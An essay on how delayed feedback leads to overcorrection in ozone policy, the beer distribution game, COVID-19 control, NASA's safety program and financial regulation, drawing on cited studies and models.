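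Chlorine in the stratosphere peaked in the late 1990s over most of the world and around 2000 over Antarctica, more than a decade after the treaty. CFCs last for decades in the air, and one of the main ones lasts for about a century, so the stock shrinks very slowly even with almost no new emissions. The official 2022 assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over Antarctica. The treaty came 13 years after the warning, and full recovery would take nearly 80 years more.

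With delays that long, waiting for harm before acting, as in the DDT example, would have worked badly. The ozone case went better partly because chemists predicted the damage eleven years before anyone reported the hole. Scientists could estimate the effect of CFCs already in the air, much as a bather might keep track of the water still in the pipe. Industry also found substitutes. The limit could recover too, because sunlight constantly makes new ozone and the layer rebuilds as chlorine declines. Years of excess chlorine did lasting harm to some people's health but did not permanently reduce the amount of ozone the stratosphere can hold.

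The treaty also has a Scientific Assessment Panel that regularly reviews the state of the ozone layer. The latest review, NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026), is the work of hundreds of scientists. Its executive summary is out, and the full report is due at the end of 2026. Regular assessments allowed governments to begin with a modest cut and strengthen it as evidence accumulated.

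Recent measurements show why such reviews have to look at long periods. In its yearly ozone bulletin, the UN's World Meteorological Organization (WMO, 2026) ranked the 2025 Antarctic ozone hole as the fourth or fifth weakest since 1992. At its worst, the hole was missing 36.7 million tonnes of ozone, compared with an average of 50.1 million for 1990 to 2010. A year later the hole was the largest in a decade, covering 10.5 million square miles on September 18, according to ABC News' *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026). NOAA (2026), the US agency that helps to measure the hole, attributed the greater loss to the weather and said that long-term recovery was still on track. A regulator who responded to each year's change would have relaxed the rules after 2025 and tightened them after 2026, although neither year's hole was a good guide to the underlying stock of chlorine.

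Hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced many of the older gases, do not destroy ozone, but some trap thousands of times as much heat as carbon dioxide. Wang (2026), in *世界气象组织：全球臭氧层恢复持续见效*, a report for China's Xinhua news agency, describes how governments extended the Montreal Protocol to cover them. Under the Kigali Amendment, agreed in 2016, countries must gradually reduce their use of these gases.

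## The beer game: people who overcorrect when results are late

The shower and pond equations assume a correction rule. Researchers have studied what rule people follow when results arrive late by putting them in charge of simulated systems and recording every decision. The best-known simulation is the beer distribution game, which MIT developed to teach management students about feedback.

Four players form a supply chain. Customers buy beer from a retailer, who orders from a wholesaler, who orders from a distributor, who orders from a factory. Each week every player decides how much to order or, at the factory, how much to brew. An order takes four weeks to arrive, or three at the factory, and longer if the supplier has run out. Each case in stock costs 50 cents a week, and each case that a player owes a customer costs a dollar. The team with the lowest total cost wins. Players may not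 talk to each other, and only the retailer sees what the customers buy.

Customers buy four cases a week at first, then eight a week from week 5 until the end. Nothing else outside the players' control changes.

### Swings that the customers did not cause

*Modeling Managerial Behavior* (Sterman, 1987), a working paper published in *Management Science* in 1989, analysed games played by MIT students and business executives. Of the 48 games (192 players), Sterman kept the 11 (44 players) whose handwritten records had few errors. The discarded games tended to have slightly wilder swings, so the sample probably makes the players look a little better than they were.

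The average team's costs were $2,028, compared with $204 for a computer using a simple ordering rule with well-chosen settings and no more information than the players had. Orders and stocks swung with an average period of 21 weeks, and the swings in orders grew from the retailer to the factory. Supply-chain researchers call this growth the bullwhip effect.

| Average of 11 games | Highest weekly order (cases) | Week of highest order | Largest backlog (cases) | Largest stock (cases) |
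|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 8 | 5 | | |
| Retailer | 15 | 16 | 25 | 20 |
| Wholesaler | 19 | 16 | 46 | 41 |
| Distributor | 27 | 21 | 45 | 49 |
| Factory | 32 | 20 | 23 | 50 |

After the game, Sterman asked the players to sketch what the customers had bought. Most drew a curve that rose to between 12 and 40 cases a week and then fell. They blamed erratic customers for their losses, and some refused to believe the real figures. Many thought better forecasts would have helped, although a perfect forecast would not have stopped them ordering too much.

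### The ordering rule

Sterman proposed that players start from the orders they expect to receive and then adjust for any shortage:

O = max(0, L + α(S′ − S − βQ))

O is the player's order this week, and L is the number of cases the player expects the next customer down the chain to order. S is the stock in hand, minus any backlog. Q is the supply line, which is everything the player has ordered but not yet received. S′ is a target for the total of the stock and whatever part of the supply line the player counts. The max is there because nobody can order a negative amount.

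The other two symbols describe the player. The fraction α is the share of a shortage that the player tries to correct each week, which makes it the gain of the loop. The fraction β is the share of the supply line that the player takes into account. A player with a β of 1 counts a case on order the same as a case in the storeroom, while one with a β of 0 ignores each order until it arrives. Sterman compares the latter to a hungry diner who orders another dinner every time the waiter passes, until the first one arrives.

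Suppose a player's stock is 12 cases below target, demand is steady at four cases a week, orders take four weeks to arrive and α is one half. The table shows the extra cases the player orders, beyond the usual four a week, before any of them arrive.

| Week | β = 0 | β = 1/3 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 6 | 3.5 | 0.8 |
| Total extra | 24 | 18.6 | 11.3 |

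The player who ignores the supply line sees the same shortage for four weeks and orders half of it each time, so 24 cases are on their way to fill a gap of 12. By week 9 the stock is 15 cases above target. The player then orders little or nothing for several weeks, and by week 17 the stock is 10 cases short again. The player with a β of 1 never overshoots. That player could raise α to 1, order all 12 cases in the first week and then go back to ordering four. Sterman's computer did best with α and β both equal to 1. This is the exception from the first section, in which an operator who tracks every pending correction can respond strongly despite a long delay.

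Sterman estimated the rule separately for each player, and on average it accounted for 71 per cent of the variation in orders. The average β was 0.34, and only five of the 44 players counted more than two-thirds of their supply line. Two factories show how much β matters. At one, the player had an α of 0.65 and a β of 0. When the distributor's orders rose from 4 to 20 cases a week, this player's rose from 4 to 50, and the factory's stock later reached 69 cases. At the other factory, the player counted the whole supply line and corrected about a third of any shortage each week. The distributor there ordered more erratically, peaking at 50 cases a week, but the factory's orders rose only 85 per cent as much as the distributor's.

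Neglect of the supply line explains only part of the pattern. The average α was 0.26, so with a delay of four weeks the product of gain and delay is about 1. In the shower equation, a product of this size produces an overshoot followed by shrinking swings, even for somebody who forgets every pending order. The chain adds to the problem, because one player's excessive order is the next player's demand. A supplier who runs out of stock also lengthens the customer's delay just when the customer is ordering most.

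### What information, instruction and experience change

Sterman's players did not know what customers would buy, so they might reasonably have read the jump from four cases to eight as the start of a trend. Croson and Donohue (2006), in *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, removed this possibility by telling 44 students that weekly demand would be a random number from 0 to 8, each equally likely, and leaving the statement on the board throughout the game. All 44 still gave the supply line less weight than the stock in hand. Croson and Donohue then let another 44 students see everybody's stock levels, and 42 of them did the same. The average variance of orders fell by about half for distributors and by 37 per cent for factories, but by only 6 per cent for retailers. Players near the factory could apparently anticipate a customer's shortage and prepare for it.

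Croson and Donohue ran the first version of the game with members of a logistics managers' association. Their swings were smaller than the students', but 15 of the 16 whose results were used still underweighted the supply line. Many already knew the game, so the smaller swings may not reflect their work experience.

In 2014 Croson, Donohue and colleagues, in *Order Stability in Supply Chains*, went further and told every player that customers would buy exactly four cases every week. The game began with no shortage, so a team could minimise its costs by ordering four cases each week, but no team stayed close to that. About 72 per cent of players ordered some other amount, usually more than four, before anything in the game had changed. Several wrote afterwards that they had wanted extra stock in case their teammates did something foolish.

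The researchers then tried three remedies with other players. In the first, they announced the cost-minimising rule to everybody, including an explicit instruction to count outstanding orders. In the second, they announced the rule and replaced the other three players with computers that followed it. In the third, they gave each player 12 spare cases at the start without announcing the rule.

| Condition | Median β | Median α | Median standard deviation of orders |
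|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, announced demand | 0.08 | 0.47 | 15.7 |
| Best rule also announced | 0.10 | 0.28 | 5.4 |
| Best rule announced, computer teammates | 0.14 | 0.24 | 1.7 |
| Spare stock, rule not announced | 0.24 | 0.26 | 3.8 |

The orders became much steadier, but none of the increases in β was statistically significant. (For the computer teammates, the fair comparison is with retailers in the first condition, whose orders had a standard deviation of 3.9.) The remedies seem to have worked mostly by making people react less strongly. The evidence that α fell is only marginal, but when Croson and colleagues lowered it from 0.47 to 0.28 in a simulation and changed nothing else, the factory's first peak in orders fell from 16 cases to 10 and total costs fell by 19 per cent. They compare the players to drivers, who have to brake hard if they follow too closely but can ease off the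 accelerator if they leave a gap.

Nine of the 40 players with computer teammates did learn the rule and ordered four cases every week. The estimates of α and β exclude them because their orders never varied.

The benefit of sharing stock levels has held up only partly. Katok and Hyndman (2023), in *Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”*, repeated that comparison with far more students. Sharing stock levels significantly reduced swings among 224 students at the University of Wisconsin–Madison (p = 0.048), but not among 260 students at the University of Texas at Dallas (p = 0.221). The original result was borderline on the same test (p = 0.056). In *Response to Replication Report for “Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect”* (2022), Croson and Donohue pointed out that some of the Dallas students had played from home, where they may have been less sure what their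 teammates knew. They also noted that most students now learn about the bullwhip effect in class.

The replication did not test whether players neglect the supply line. Several other experiments support that finding, but they use nearly the same game and share some authors. Automation does not reliably solve the problem. According to *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026), AI agents playing the beer game can vary their orders between runs even when demand and stocks are identical.

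### Fisheries and forest fires

People make similar mistakes when they play alone. For *Not Only the Tragedy of the Commons*, Moxnes (1998) gave each of 83 people, most of them from Norway's fishing industry, exclusive rights to a simulated fish stock that nobody had yet fished. On average, they built 60 per cent too much fishing capacity and reduced the stock to 15 per cent below its best level. They did this without competitors, although economists usually blame overfishing on competition, since one boat can catch the fish that another leaves behind. For the earlier *Crisis Management of a Renewable Resource*, Moxnes (1996) asked people to set reindeer quotas in a district where the animals had already eaten most of the lichen. Every participant allowed too much grazing.

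Better information does help in such tasks. In *An Experimental Analysis of Optimal Renewable Resource Management*, Hey, Neugebauer and Sadrieh (2009) gave sole owners of a simulated fishery four levels of information, and the owners' losses grew as their information about the fish got worse.

A forest fire is a different kind of problem because it grows by itself. The Swedish psychologist Berndt Brehmer helped to design a simulation in which the player is a fire chief who sends out units that take time to have any effect. In one experiment, some fires needed a different response from others, and the researchers varied how often each kind came up to see whether people would learn the delays or do what had worked most often. The participants did not learn the delays. They mostly sent more units than the fire required, to be safe, and earlier studies had found the same fast, massive response.

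Ordering too much beer is plainly a mistake, but sending too many fire engines may not be, because a fire chief who underreacts may never catch up with the fire. The pond in the first section similarly needs a gain above its growth rate. Overreacting is still a crude habit, since people who have not learned the delay cannot tell how much response is enough.

### Is a government one of these players?

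A legislature's supply line consists of the rules it has passed that are not yet in force and those in force whose effects have yet to appear. If rules replace cases of beer and years replace weeks, the player with a β of 0 corresponds to a parliament that sees the same harm in four successive years, passes half the necessary rules each time, and ends up with twice as many as it needed.

Sterman doubted that any manager forgets what is on order. He argued that the problem arises in real economies because the supply line is divided among competitors who do not know each other's plans. Commercial construction and machine tools, for example, are prone to boom and bust, and both have long delays and firms that know little about what others have already started. Rule-making can be divided in the same way. A national parliament, a dozen state legislatures and several agencies may all respond to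 one scandal, each counting only its own pending rules. They may also distrust one another, as the beer game's players do, and legislate in case the others do not.

More time and better data would not necessarily prevent this. In the experiment reported in Sterman (1989), *Misperceptions of Feedback in Dynamic Decision Making*, each player ran the investment side of a simulated economy alone, with perfect information and no time limit. The players still produced large cycles and failed to account for investments they had already begun.

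However, there are good reasons to doubt the comparison. Statutes are public documents with starting dates, so legislators can count them without relying on memory. Each new bill also has opponents, who have a strong incentive to point out that the last law has not yet had time to work, whereas no player in the beer game has that role. The need to assemble a majority may also keep the gain low.

How often people make decisions probably matters most. A beer game player makes about four decisions during one delay and can order the same correction again each time. A parliament that revisits a subject every five years, with laws that take two years to work, may act too slowly, but it will have seen the effect of one law before it passes the next. The risk of overcorrecting is greater for an agency that issues new guidance every few months while firms take years to comply, or for many legislatures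 acting at once.

Data from whole economies cannot show how common the neglect is. Between 1947 and 1987, American production of materials varied around its trend by 10 per cent, compared with about 6 per cent for consumer goods, as the beer game would predict. But firms that order in large batches or stock up during price promotions can produce the same pattern without any such neglect.

A model of a regulator should therefore not assume that β is 0 or 1 without evidence. Modelers can estimate β from legislative records. If lawmakers count pending rules in full, an adopted rule that has not yet taken effect should reduce the demand for new rules as much as one already in force.

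## COVID-19: delayed control of something that doubles in days

In early 2020 governments faced much the same problem as the fire chief in the previous section. The number of people with COVID-19 grew by itself, and any response took time to work. Unlike most regulators, health officials had new figures every day on cases, hospital admissions and deaths. Researchers have used these records to estimate the growth rate and the delay, so we can calculate pτ for a real attempt at control.

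### Adding up the delay

*Challenges in control of COVID-19* (Pellis, Scarabel and colleagues, 2021) estimates the medical parts of the delay from patient records. *Can the COVID-19 epidemic be controlled* (Casella, 2020) gives ranges for the delays from laboratory work and political decisions.

| Stage | Typical length in early 2020 |
|---|---|
| Infection to symptoms | About 5 days |
| Symptoms to hospital admission | About 5 days in the UK, 4 in Hong Kong, under 3 in Singapore |
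| Test to reported result | A few hours at best, a week or more at worst |
| Report to a new rule in force | 2 to 4 days |
| New rule to fewer infections | Almost immediate outside the home, later within households |

Hospital admission matters because some countries, including the UK from 13 March 2020, tested few people outside hospital. For the UK, the stages add up to 12 to 21 days.

The first sign that a measure is working can come a little sooner than this, because some people fall ill and get tested faster than average. Pellis and colleagues found that this sign typically took at least nine days to appear. After the British government told people with symptoms to isolate themselves, daily cases kept growing at the old rate for about nine days and rose roughly eightfold. Something similar happened in Italy after schools closed.

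Before restrictions, European cases doubled every three days on average. Early estimates from China had put the doubling time at six or seven days. A planner who relied on a six-day figure would have expected cases to grow less than threefold in nine days.

Casella fitted a model to four national outbreaks and found that people appeared in the official figures 9 to 12 days after they became infectious. The table adds two to four days for a decision.

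| Outbreak | Early doubling time (days) | Total delay (days) | pτ | Growth during the delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 2.5 | 14–16 | 3.9–4.4 | ×49–84 |
| Italy | 2.6 | 11–13 | 2.9–3.5 | ×19–32 |
| France | 2.8 | 14–16 | 3.5–4.0 | ×32–53 |
| UK | 3.4 | 12–14 | 2.4–2.9 | ×12–17 |

All of these values exceed 2, the theoretical limit for linear controllers. Growth had slowed somewhat by the time the lockdowns took effect, which lowers pτ to between 1.4 and 2.6, still several times Åström's practical limit of 0.33. In China and France the slowdown began before any lockdown could have caused it. Casella suggests that in France, news of the outbreak in Italy may have frightened people into changing their behavior.

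### Suppressing an epidemic and steering one

Governments nevertheless brought infections down that spring. Casella's analysis explains how they could do this despite such a high pτ, and why a more ambitious kind of control would probably have failed.

The model divides people who have caught the virus into three stocks: those who cannot yet pass it on, those who are infectious, and those who are still ill but no longer infectious. Restrictions lower the rate at which infectious people infect others. Officials see only reported cases, which lag behind the true numbers. The model treats almost everybody as still susceptible, which was reasonable at the time because even the worst outbreaks in Western Europe had infected an estimated 10 per cent of people or fewer.

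The epidemic grows when the reproduction number, R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1. Casella estimates that R began at about 4 in Italy and fell to 0.82 under lockdown, and that it fell to 0.64 in China, 0.74 in France and 0.97 in the UK.

Once R is below 1, infections fall. The government can leave the restrictions in place without adjusting them to each day's figures, so there is no feedback loop for the delay to destabilise. This strategy is called suppression. A lockdown changes the growth rate itself, whereas the pond keeper in the first section removes a certain number of tonnes of algae and the rest keep growing at the old rate.

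The delay determines how far the epidemic overshoots. Reported cases keep climbing for 9 to 12 days after a lockdown begins, and active cases, the number of people ill at one time, climb for longer because each person stays ill for about a month. In Italy active cases peaked at eight times their number on the day of the lockdown, and in France at ten times. About 4 per cent of Italy's active cases needed intensive care. At those rates, a region with 1,000 intensive-care beds could cope with 25,000 active cases, but it would have to lock down at about 3,100, when its patients needed only 125 beds. Casella warns that politicians without training in mathematical modelling may not expect so large a multiplier.

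Some governments first tried mitigation, which means letting the virus spread at a pace hospitals can handle. Britain did so until 16 March and Sweden for several months. Mitigation requires R to stay above 1 for a time, and officials must keep adjusting restrictions to hold infections to the planned path. If infections drift above that path, the excess grows by itself, as the surplus algae did.

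Casella calculates that such a policy is reliable only if pτ is below 0.156, a delay of less than a quarter of a doubling time. That limit is about half of Åström's 0.33. Casella made it strict because nobody knew precisely how much each restriction reduced transmission. One early study of 11 European countries estimated that a lockdown cut R by half, with an uncertainty range of 10 to 80 per cent. With the delays of early 2020, R can be no higher than about 1.1 under Casella's limit. At that R, infections in the Italian version of the model double only about every 52 days. Halving the delay would raise the maximum R to just 1.2.

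Holding infections level is somewhat easier, because R is then 1 and an excess does not grow, so a cautious government could correct it slowly. But if people relaxed and R rose to 1.5, infections in the Italian version of the model would double in about 11 days, roughly when officials could first respond. Doubling might be tolerable if few people were infected to begin with, but it would be disastrous if the government had chosen a level that nearly filled the hospitals.

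Casella adds that no theorem extends these limits to every possible policy. The calculation covers only linear controllers, and a lockdown that begins when cases reach a threshold is not linear. The general lesson about fragility is still convincing, because the calculation's other assumptions, such as a constant and perfectly known delay, are very favourable to control.

### When people respond to deaths

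Governments were not the only ones to respond. Weitz, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Awareness-driven behavior changes can shift the shape of epidemics away from peaks*, modelled a population whose members avoid contact when many people are dying and relax when fewer are. The rate of transmission is

β = β₀ / [1 + (D/D₀)^n]

where β₀ is the rate when nobody takes precautions, D is the number of deaths per day, D₀ is the number at which transmission halves, and n describes how sharply people react. If R would be 3 without precautions, deaths settle where precautions cut transmission to a third. In a population of ten million, with D₀ at 50 and n at 2, that is about 71 deaths a day.

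In a standard epidemic model, infections peak once and then fall because too few susceptible people remain. In this model, infections stop growing long before that because people become more careful as deaths rise. If one infection in a hundred is fatal, 71 deaths a day means about 7,100 infections a day, and at that rate it would take more than two years for two-thirds of the population to catch the virus. Until then, any fall in deaths makes people less careful, so infections and deaths rise again, which produces a long plateau.

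The plateau gives way to oscillation when deaths lag further behind infections. Weitz and colleagues simulated average hospital stays of 7 to 28 days before death and found larger swings with longer stays. Near the plateau, while nearly everybody is still susceptible, small deviations follow the same kind of trial solution as in the first section:

λ³ + (a + b + h)λ² + (a + b)hλ + abhg = 0

Here a, b and h are the rates at which people leave the latent, infectious and hospital stages, and g is the percentage by which transmission falls when deaths rise by 1 per cent. If n is 2 and R is 3 without precautions, g is 1.33. If people die without a hospital stay, deaths reach the plateau without swinging around it. An average stay of seven days produces swings about 45 days long, each roughly a tenth the size of the one before. With a stay of 28 days, the swings last about 83 days and each is a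 third the size of the one before.

In every case that Weitz and colleagues considered, small swings around the plateau eventually die away. The swings would grow only if g exceeded (a + b)(a + b + h)/ab, which is always more than 4, but g is always less than n, which Weitz and colleagues set no higher than 4. This again shows the difference between a fixed delay and one spread over a few stages. Something else must therefore have sustained the repeated waves of the real pandemic, such as a more abrupt delay, declining caution or outside shocks.

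In most of the 17 American states that Weitz and colleagues examined, people began to move around more before deaths had peaked, which suggests that caution was declining. In the simple model, by contrast, people become more careful for as long as deaths are rising. The researchers could reproduce the observed pattern by adding fatigue, so that movement returned to normal as total deaths accumulated, together with lasting precautions such as masks. They presented this version as a proof of concept and did not fit it to each state.

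### Perceived risk and fatigue in models of many waves

Hazhir Rahmandad, Tse Yang Lim and John Sterman studied repeated waves and fatigue in 92 nations in *Behavioral dynamics of COVID-19* (2021). Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan cite that study in *A missing behavioural feedback in COVID-19 models* (2022) as evidence that a delayed response to risk predicts the waves. They also report that the estimated strength of this response differed about a hundredfold between communities. By their account, all communities eventually reduce contact enough to bring R near 1, but many more people die first in the less responsive ones.

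Rahmandad, Xu and Ghaffarzadegan (2022), in *Enhancing long-term forecasting*, tested a simpler model of the same kind. Its equation for transmission is

β = β₀ w / (1 + uf)^c

The factor w stands for the weather, u and c describe how strongly people and governments respond, and f is the perceived risk of death. Perceived risk follows the actual death rate with an exponential delay, like the bather's impression of the water. It can rise and fall at different speeds, because people may take precautions faster than they abandon them. When deaths rise, perceived risk rises after a delay and contact falls. Deaths then decline, but people and governments remain cautious until perceived risk has fallen too, and the next wave begins as they relax.

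For each of 46 dates, Rahmandad and colleagues fitted the model separately to 53 American states and territories, using only the data available by then, and forecast deaths up to 20 weeks ahead. The model did better than the median of the forecasts collected by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and was second best among the individual models for forecasts more than five weeks ahead. Without the response to perceived risk, it did worse than most of them. This is strong evidence that including this response improves forecasts, although the researchers built the model after the events and acknowledge that hindsight probably helped.

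This model does not include fatigue. *Risk-mediated transmission dynamics govern epidemic trajectories beyond physical mobility* (Omori, Ito and colleagues, 2026) includes it through a threshold, the number of daily cases that produces half of the greatest possible reduction in transmission. The threshold rises with the total number of cases so far, so a later wave must be larger than an earlier one to make people equally careful. Official restrictions also lose force in that paper's model as they accumulate. Both effects lower the gain, and the rising threshold also raises the level of infection at which the loop would settle.

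It is less clear how much fatigue there was. *Intervention Fatigue is the Primary Cause of Strong Secondary Waves* (Rypdal, Bianchi and Rypdal, 2020) attributes the large second waves of autumn 2020 to it. Yet in *Understanding the dynamics and interplay of public support and adherence*, a study of 20,475 people in the Netherlands from December 2020 to March 2022, support for the rules rose and fell with the severity of the pandemic while reported adherence stayed mostly stable. However, people who say they follow a rule may still see more friends, and the study began after the second wave had taken hold. In *Impact of local COVID-19 incidence on health care personnel risk perception*, health workers reported an average of 0.68 fewer social activities when local infections were high than when they were low, which offers some support for the idea that people respond to risk.

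### Rival explanations of the waves

Countries had between three and seven waves by late 2022. New variants, the seasons, fading immunity and holidays could all have contributed, and any of them could cause a wave even if the response were not delayed.

The evidence against variants as the cause of repeated waves is strongest for 2020. Omori and colleagues studied England, Florida, Hong Kong, New York, Qatar, Tokyo and Victoria, using data that ended in November or December of that year, before the Alpha variant dominated. They compared three models, all of which included humidity. The first also used official restrictions, the second used phone data on people's movements, and the third used restrictions and a delayed response to reported cases. The model with the delayed response fitted best in all seven places, even after a penalty for its extra parameters.

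Fading immunity is also an unlikely cause of the early waves, because most people had never had the virus and so had no immunity to lose. Rahmandad and colleagues argue that, over the longer period, fading immunity should have produced waves at similar intervals in different countries, which did not happen. They also point out that the waves were not fully seasonal and that many peaks did not coincide with a new dominant variant.

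Seasons still had some effect. Adding weather improved the American forecasts, especially those made many weeks ahead. But Omori and colleagues' model predicted that drier winter air would raise R by a factor of 1.3 in Hong Kong and Qatar and set off new surges, which did not come. They think contact tracing and quarantine prevented them. The failed prediction counts against a simple seasonal explanation and means that the delayed response in their model left out something important in those two places.

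The effect of holidays is harder to assess. Rahmandad and colleagues' forecasting model produces waves without holidays, so they were not necessary for waves to occur, but they may have changed the timing or size of particular peaks. Comparing places with different holidays would be a better test, because holiday dates are known and don't depend on the level of infection.

Rahmandad and colleagues report that R averaged 0.97 across all countries up to May 2022, with 140 countries between 0.9 and 1.1, and attribute this to people's response to risk. The average is weaker evidence for that explanation than it seems, because R could hardly have stayed far from 1 for long, whatever the cause. If each infection led to the next after a week, an R of 1.1 sustained for two years would multiply daily infections about 20,000 times, and the virus would run out of people to infect.

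A good fit is not decisive evidence of feedback either. *A COVID-19 model incorporating variants, vaccination, waning immunity, and population behavior* fits two years of cases in five countries by moving people's caution from one set level to another, with no rule tying caution to infections. Models with similar fits can also disagree about the disease itself. *Comparative evaluation of behavioral epidemic models using COVID-19 data* (Gozzi, Perra and Vespignani, 2025) compares three models of the first wave in nine places. A feedback model was the most probable in four places and a model based on phone data in the other five. In Santiago de Chile, the phone-data model estimated R before any precautions at 4.2, while the two feedback models estimated it at below 1.9.

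More data on behavior would help researchers choose between them. *A systematic review of COVID-19 epidemic models with endogenous human behaviour* (D'Agnese, Melegaro and colleagues, 2026) covers 128 models in which people respond to the epidemic, few of which made much use of such data. Only 24 per cent explicitly included both voluntary changes and government orders. Omori and colleagues include both but find their delays hard to tell apart, because officials and the public were reacting to the same case numbers. The waves of 2020 are therefore good evidence that whole societies respond late, but much weaker evidence of how late governments alone respond.

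From 2021, causes of waves other than delayed control became more important. *Quantifying the COVID-19 endgame* (Rahmandad and Sterman, 2022) uses a model of 93 countries and attributes continuing waves of reinfection to fading immunity and the highly transmissible Omicron variant. *Long-term Coexistence of Epidemics and Risk Awareness* (2026) gives an example in which waves occur even if nobody responds to risk, because births supply new susceptible people. Adding awareness of risk to that example makes the waves longer and slower to fade, but cuts the share of people infected in the long run by 73 per cent.

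### What made control possible

Two features made the pandemic easier to control despite its speed. Infections began to fall almost as soon as contact fell far enough, whereas stopping AI development would not remove capabilities that already exist. Officials also had a daily count of infections, the quantity they were trying to control. The count missed many infections, but if it missed a constant share, it still gave the correct growth rate. Within about two weeks, officials could usually tell whether a lockdown had pushed R below 1, and tighten it if not.

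Faster testing would have helped further. *Effective pandemic policy design through feedback does not need accurate predictions* simulates a government that adjusts restrictions using hospital test results that are 14 days old. With rapid public tests whose results are two days old, the government can respond about two and a half times as strongly to a given rise in cases. Total cases are then 80 per cent lower, and restrictions are 6.7 per cent lower on average.

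## Oversight that tightens after a disaster and then relaxes: NASA and financial regulation

Health officials in 2020 could count new infections every day, but space shuttle managers had no comparable measure of risk, because a flight that nearly fails can look much like one that was never in trouble. The shuttle flew 24 successful missions before Challenger broke apart in January 1986, and another 87 before Columbia broke apart in February 2003. Each accident killed seven people.

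The Columbia Accident Investigation Board expected to find a vigorous safety organisation at NASA but found the "vestiges" of one. *What System Safety Engineering Can Learn from the Columbia Accident*, by Leveson and Cutcher-Gershenfeld, traces the decline from the strong safety program NASA built after a fire killed three Apollo astronauts in 1967. By 2003 the program still had its name, but most of its important functions had disappeared or passed to contractors.

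In these cases, strictness, meaning how much an overseer slows or restricts the regulated activity, rises after a disaster and then gradually falls. Strictness and disasters form a balancing loop with a very long delay if the looser oversight helps to cause the next disaster. If disasters instead happen by chance, regardless of what the overseer does, the rises and falls in strictness are only a series of separate reactions.

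### How success wears down a safety program

After the Columbia accident, Nancy Leveson, Nicolas Dulac and others at MIT built a system-dynamics model of NASA's safety program. Dulac, Leveson and colleagues (2005), in *Using System Dynamics for Safety and Risk Management in Complex Engineering Systems*, describe how it began as a diagram of a few loops:

- Successful launches raise expectations, so managers plan more launches, and further success raises expectations again (a reinforcing loop).
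- When engineers fix problems and nothing goes wrong, people grow complacent and put less effort into safety (a balancing loop).
- More launches with less safety work eventually lead to an accident, which ends the run of success (a balancing loop).

A later version, in *A Hybrid Approach to the Creation of Dynamic Risk Management Models* by Dulac, Owens and colleagues, adds a reinforcing loop in which production delays increase the pressure to perform, which lowers the priority of safety.

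In this account, attention to safety recovers only after an accident, and accidents usually happen some years after managers cut safety work. Until then, the cuts appear harmless, so managers make more of them. A simple simulation of these feedback loops oscillated, with risk rising gradually and unnoticed as safety effort shrank. Dulac and colleagues concluded that managers should examine safety most carefully when the program seems most successful.

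*Modeling, Analyzing, and Engineering NASA's Safety Culture* (Leveson, Barrett and colleagues, 2005) describes the much larger model the team built next, which has nine connected parts. One part models the standing of the safety staff. When managers give safety a low priority, the safety office loses status and influence, morale falls, and able engineers prefer to work elsewhere. The office's analyses then get worse, which gives managers less reason to listen to it. Another part models how successful the program looks to senior managers, who judge by launches and accidents. Engineers judge by the problems colleagues report, so the two groups can hold very different views of the same shuttle.

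Leveson and colleagues ran this model for 1,000 simulated months, or 83 years. After each accident, concern for safety briefly exceeded concern for performance. Efforts to fix underlying causes lasted about as long as the shuttle was grounded. Risk dipped slightly and then began rising again, partly because the shuttles were ageing and engineers had put off maintenance. The larger model therefore behaves less like a thermostat than the simple one, because risk mostly rises even as attention to safety swings up and down.

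In the model, risk escalated quickly if NASA used the attention after each accident to fix only the symptoms, such as the foam that struck Columbia's wing. Fixing only the underlying causes worked best. Doing some of both worked less well because the budget couldn't grow and neither job got finished.

### Two hundred runs of a new safety authority

The accident board recommended that NASA set up an Independent Technical Authority, a group of senior engineers with their own budget and chain of command who would control technical standards. NASA asked the MIT team to look for weaknesses in the plan, and the team reported in June 2005. The team added the authority to the model and ran the model 200 times, randomly varying the authority's settings by up to 30 per cent in either direction.

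The runs fell into two patterns. In more than three-quarters of them, the authority's credibility rose quickly, fell somewhat as people came to regard safety as a solved problem, and then levelled off. Risk stayed low for decades. In the other runs, credibility rose at first and then collapsed, and serious accidents became frequent.

No single setting determined which of the two patterns occurred. The failures came from combinations of too little money, too few staff, weak support from management and too little power over operational decisions. Below a certain level of credibility, a reinforcing loop took over. More incidents meant more investigations, overworked staff cut corners, and poor investigations led to weak repairs and more incidents. Accidents brought new money and attention, but by then the authority had too little credibility to use them. This resembles the overshoot and collapse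 of a fish stock, in that the correction arrives after the credibility it depends on has been lost.

Dulac and colleagues also looked for early warnings. Waivers, which are formal permissions to fly without meeting a requirement, piled up only once risk was already rising fast, when overwhelmed staff began issuing them to keep the shuttle flying. The number of incidents under investigation was more useful, provided that staff heard about the incidents, because it rose at the same time as risk. The best early sign was the authority's credibility. Nobody can measure that directly, so the team suggested watching whether the authority could still recruit the best engineers.

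In the successful runs, credibility declined slowly and settled, until an accident late in the run revived interest in safety. According to *ESMD Final Report*, a later study by the same MIT laboratory, the modellers inserted that accident themselves. The runs are therefore not evidence of a natural cycle.

The figure of three-quarters also does not measure the real authority's chance of success, since it depends on the team's choice of baseline and of a 30 per cent range. To check the 2005 model, the team asked experts to review each part and judged whether the results were reasonable. Much of the model's content came from reports on the Challenger and Columbia accidents, so it was almost certain to reproduce the account in those reports. The model is better evidence about which remedies could work if that account is right. One such remedy is to have an outside body enforce safety standards,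 so that a run of successful launches no longer leads to cuts in safety work.

### Three centuries of booms and crashes

Lenders and their regulators also tend to feel safest when risk is building, because few borrowers default while prices are rising. *Regulatory Cycles* (Dagher 2018), an International Monetary Fund working paper, compares ten financial booms that ended in crashes, from the South Sea Bubble of 1720 to the crises that began in 2008. According to The New Republic, the booms took place in England, Ireland, Spain, Sweden, the United States, Japan and South Korea.

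Dagher calls regulation pro-cyclical if it helps credit and asset prices grow in a boom and restricts credit in a bust. Almost every episode fits this definition. During the boom, governments loosened rules, supervised banks lightly and often subsidised credit. After the crash, voters usually replaced the government, and the new one tightened the rules and created new agencies. Sweden's banking crisis of the 1990s fits least well, and Dagher wonders whether stronger institutions were the reason.

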